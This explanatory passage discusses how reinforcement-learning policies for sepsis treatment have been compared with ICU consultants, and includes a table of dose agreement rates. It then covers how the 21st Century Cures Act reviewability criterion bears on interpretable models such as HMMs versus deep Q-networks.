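Researchers can compare a policy with clinicians before it influences any treatment. In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) compared theirs with three consultants in a pilot using ten patient records. They modelled sepsis as a POMDP but used a recurrent neural network to summarise each patient's history, so their policy has no short list of states to inspect. For each decision, the consultants gave a dose and said how uncertain they were. The researchers counted how often other doses fell within the consultants' ranges.

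| Source of the dose | Fluid doses within a consultant's range (%) | Vasopressor doses within a consultant's range (%) | Vasopressor doses outside all three ranges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the records | 58 | 70 | 3 |
| AI Clinician's model | 62 | 47 | 23 |
| New deep policy | 64 | 64 | 3 |

The new policy did better than the AI Clinician on vasopressors, but the percentages are consistent with only about 30 decisions, so 23 per cent would be seven. For fluids, the consultants found the doses that real patients had received less acceptable than those of either algorithm. The original clinicians may have known something that the records left out, or the consultants may have disagreed with them. In either case, agreement with three consultants measures how plausible a policy is, not whether it benefits patients.

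In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues reported that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. None of the experiments in this section had clinicians treat patients on the advice of an HMM, so they don't show whether its readable states would improve care.

US law gives developers a reason to make their software's advice reviewable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software that meets four criteria does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. One criterion is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. Software with a readable model must still meet the other three criteria to be exempt.

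An HMM could easily satisfy part of this criterion by showing an intensivist its belief about the patient's state, the readings that changed that belief and the blood pressure it predicts after each dose. The alpha-vectors used to choose the dose would be harder for her to review, and a deep Q-network would give her only scores. The criterion concerns what the software allows her to review and does not ensure that she has time to do so while a patient's blood pressure is falling.
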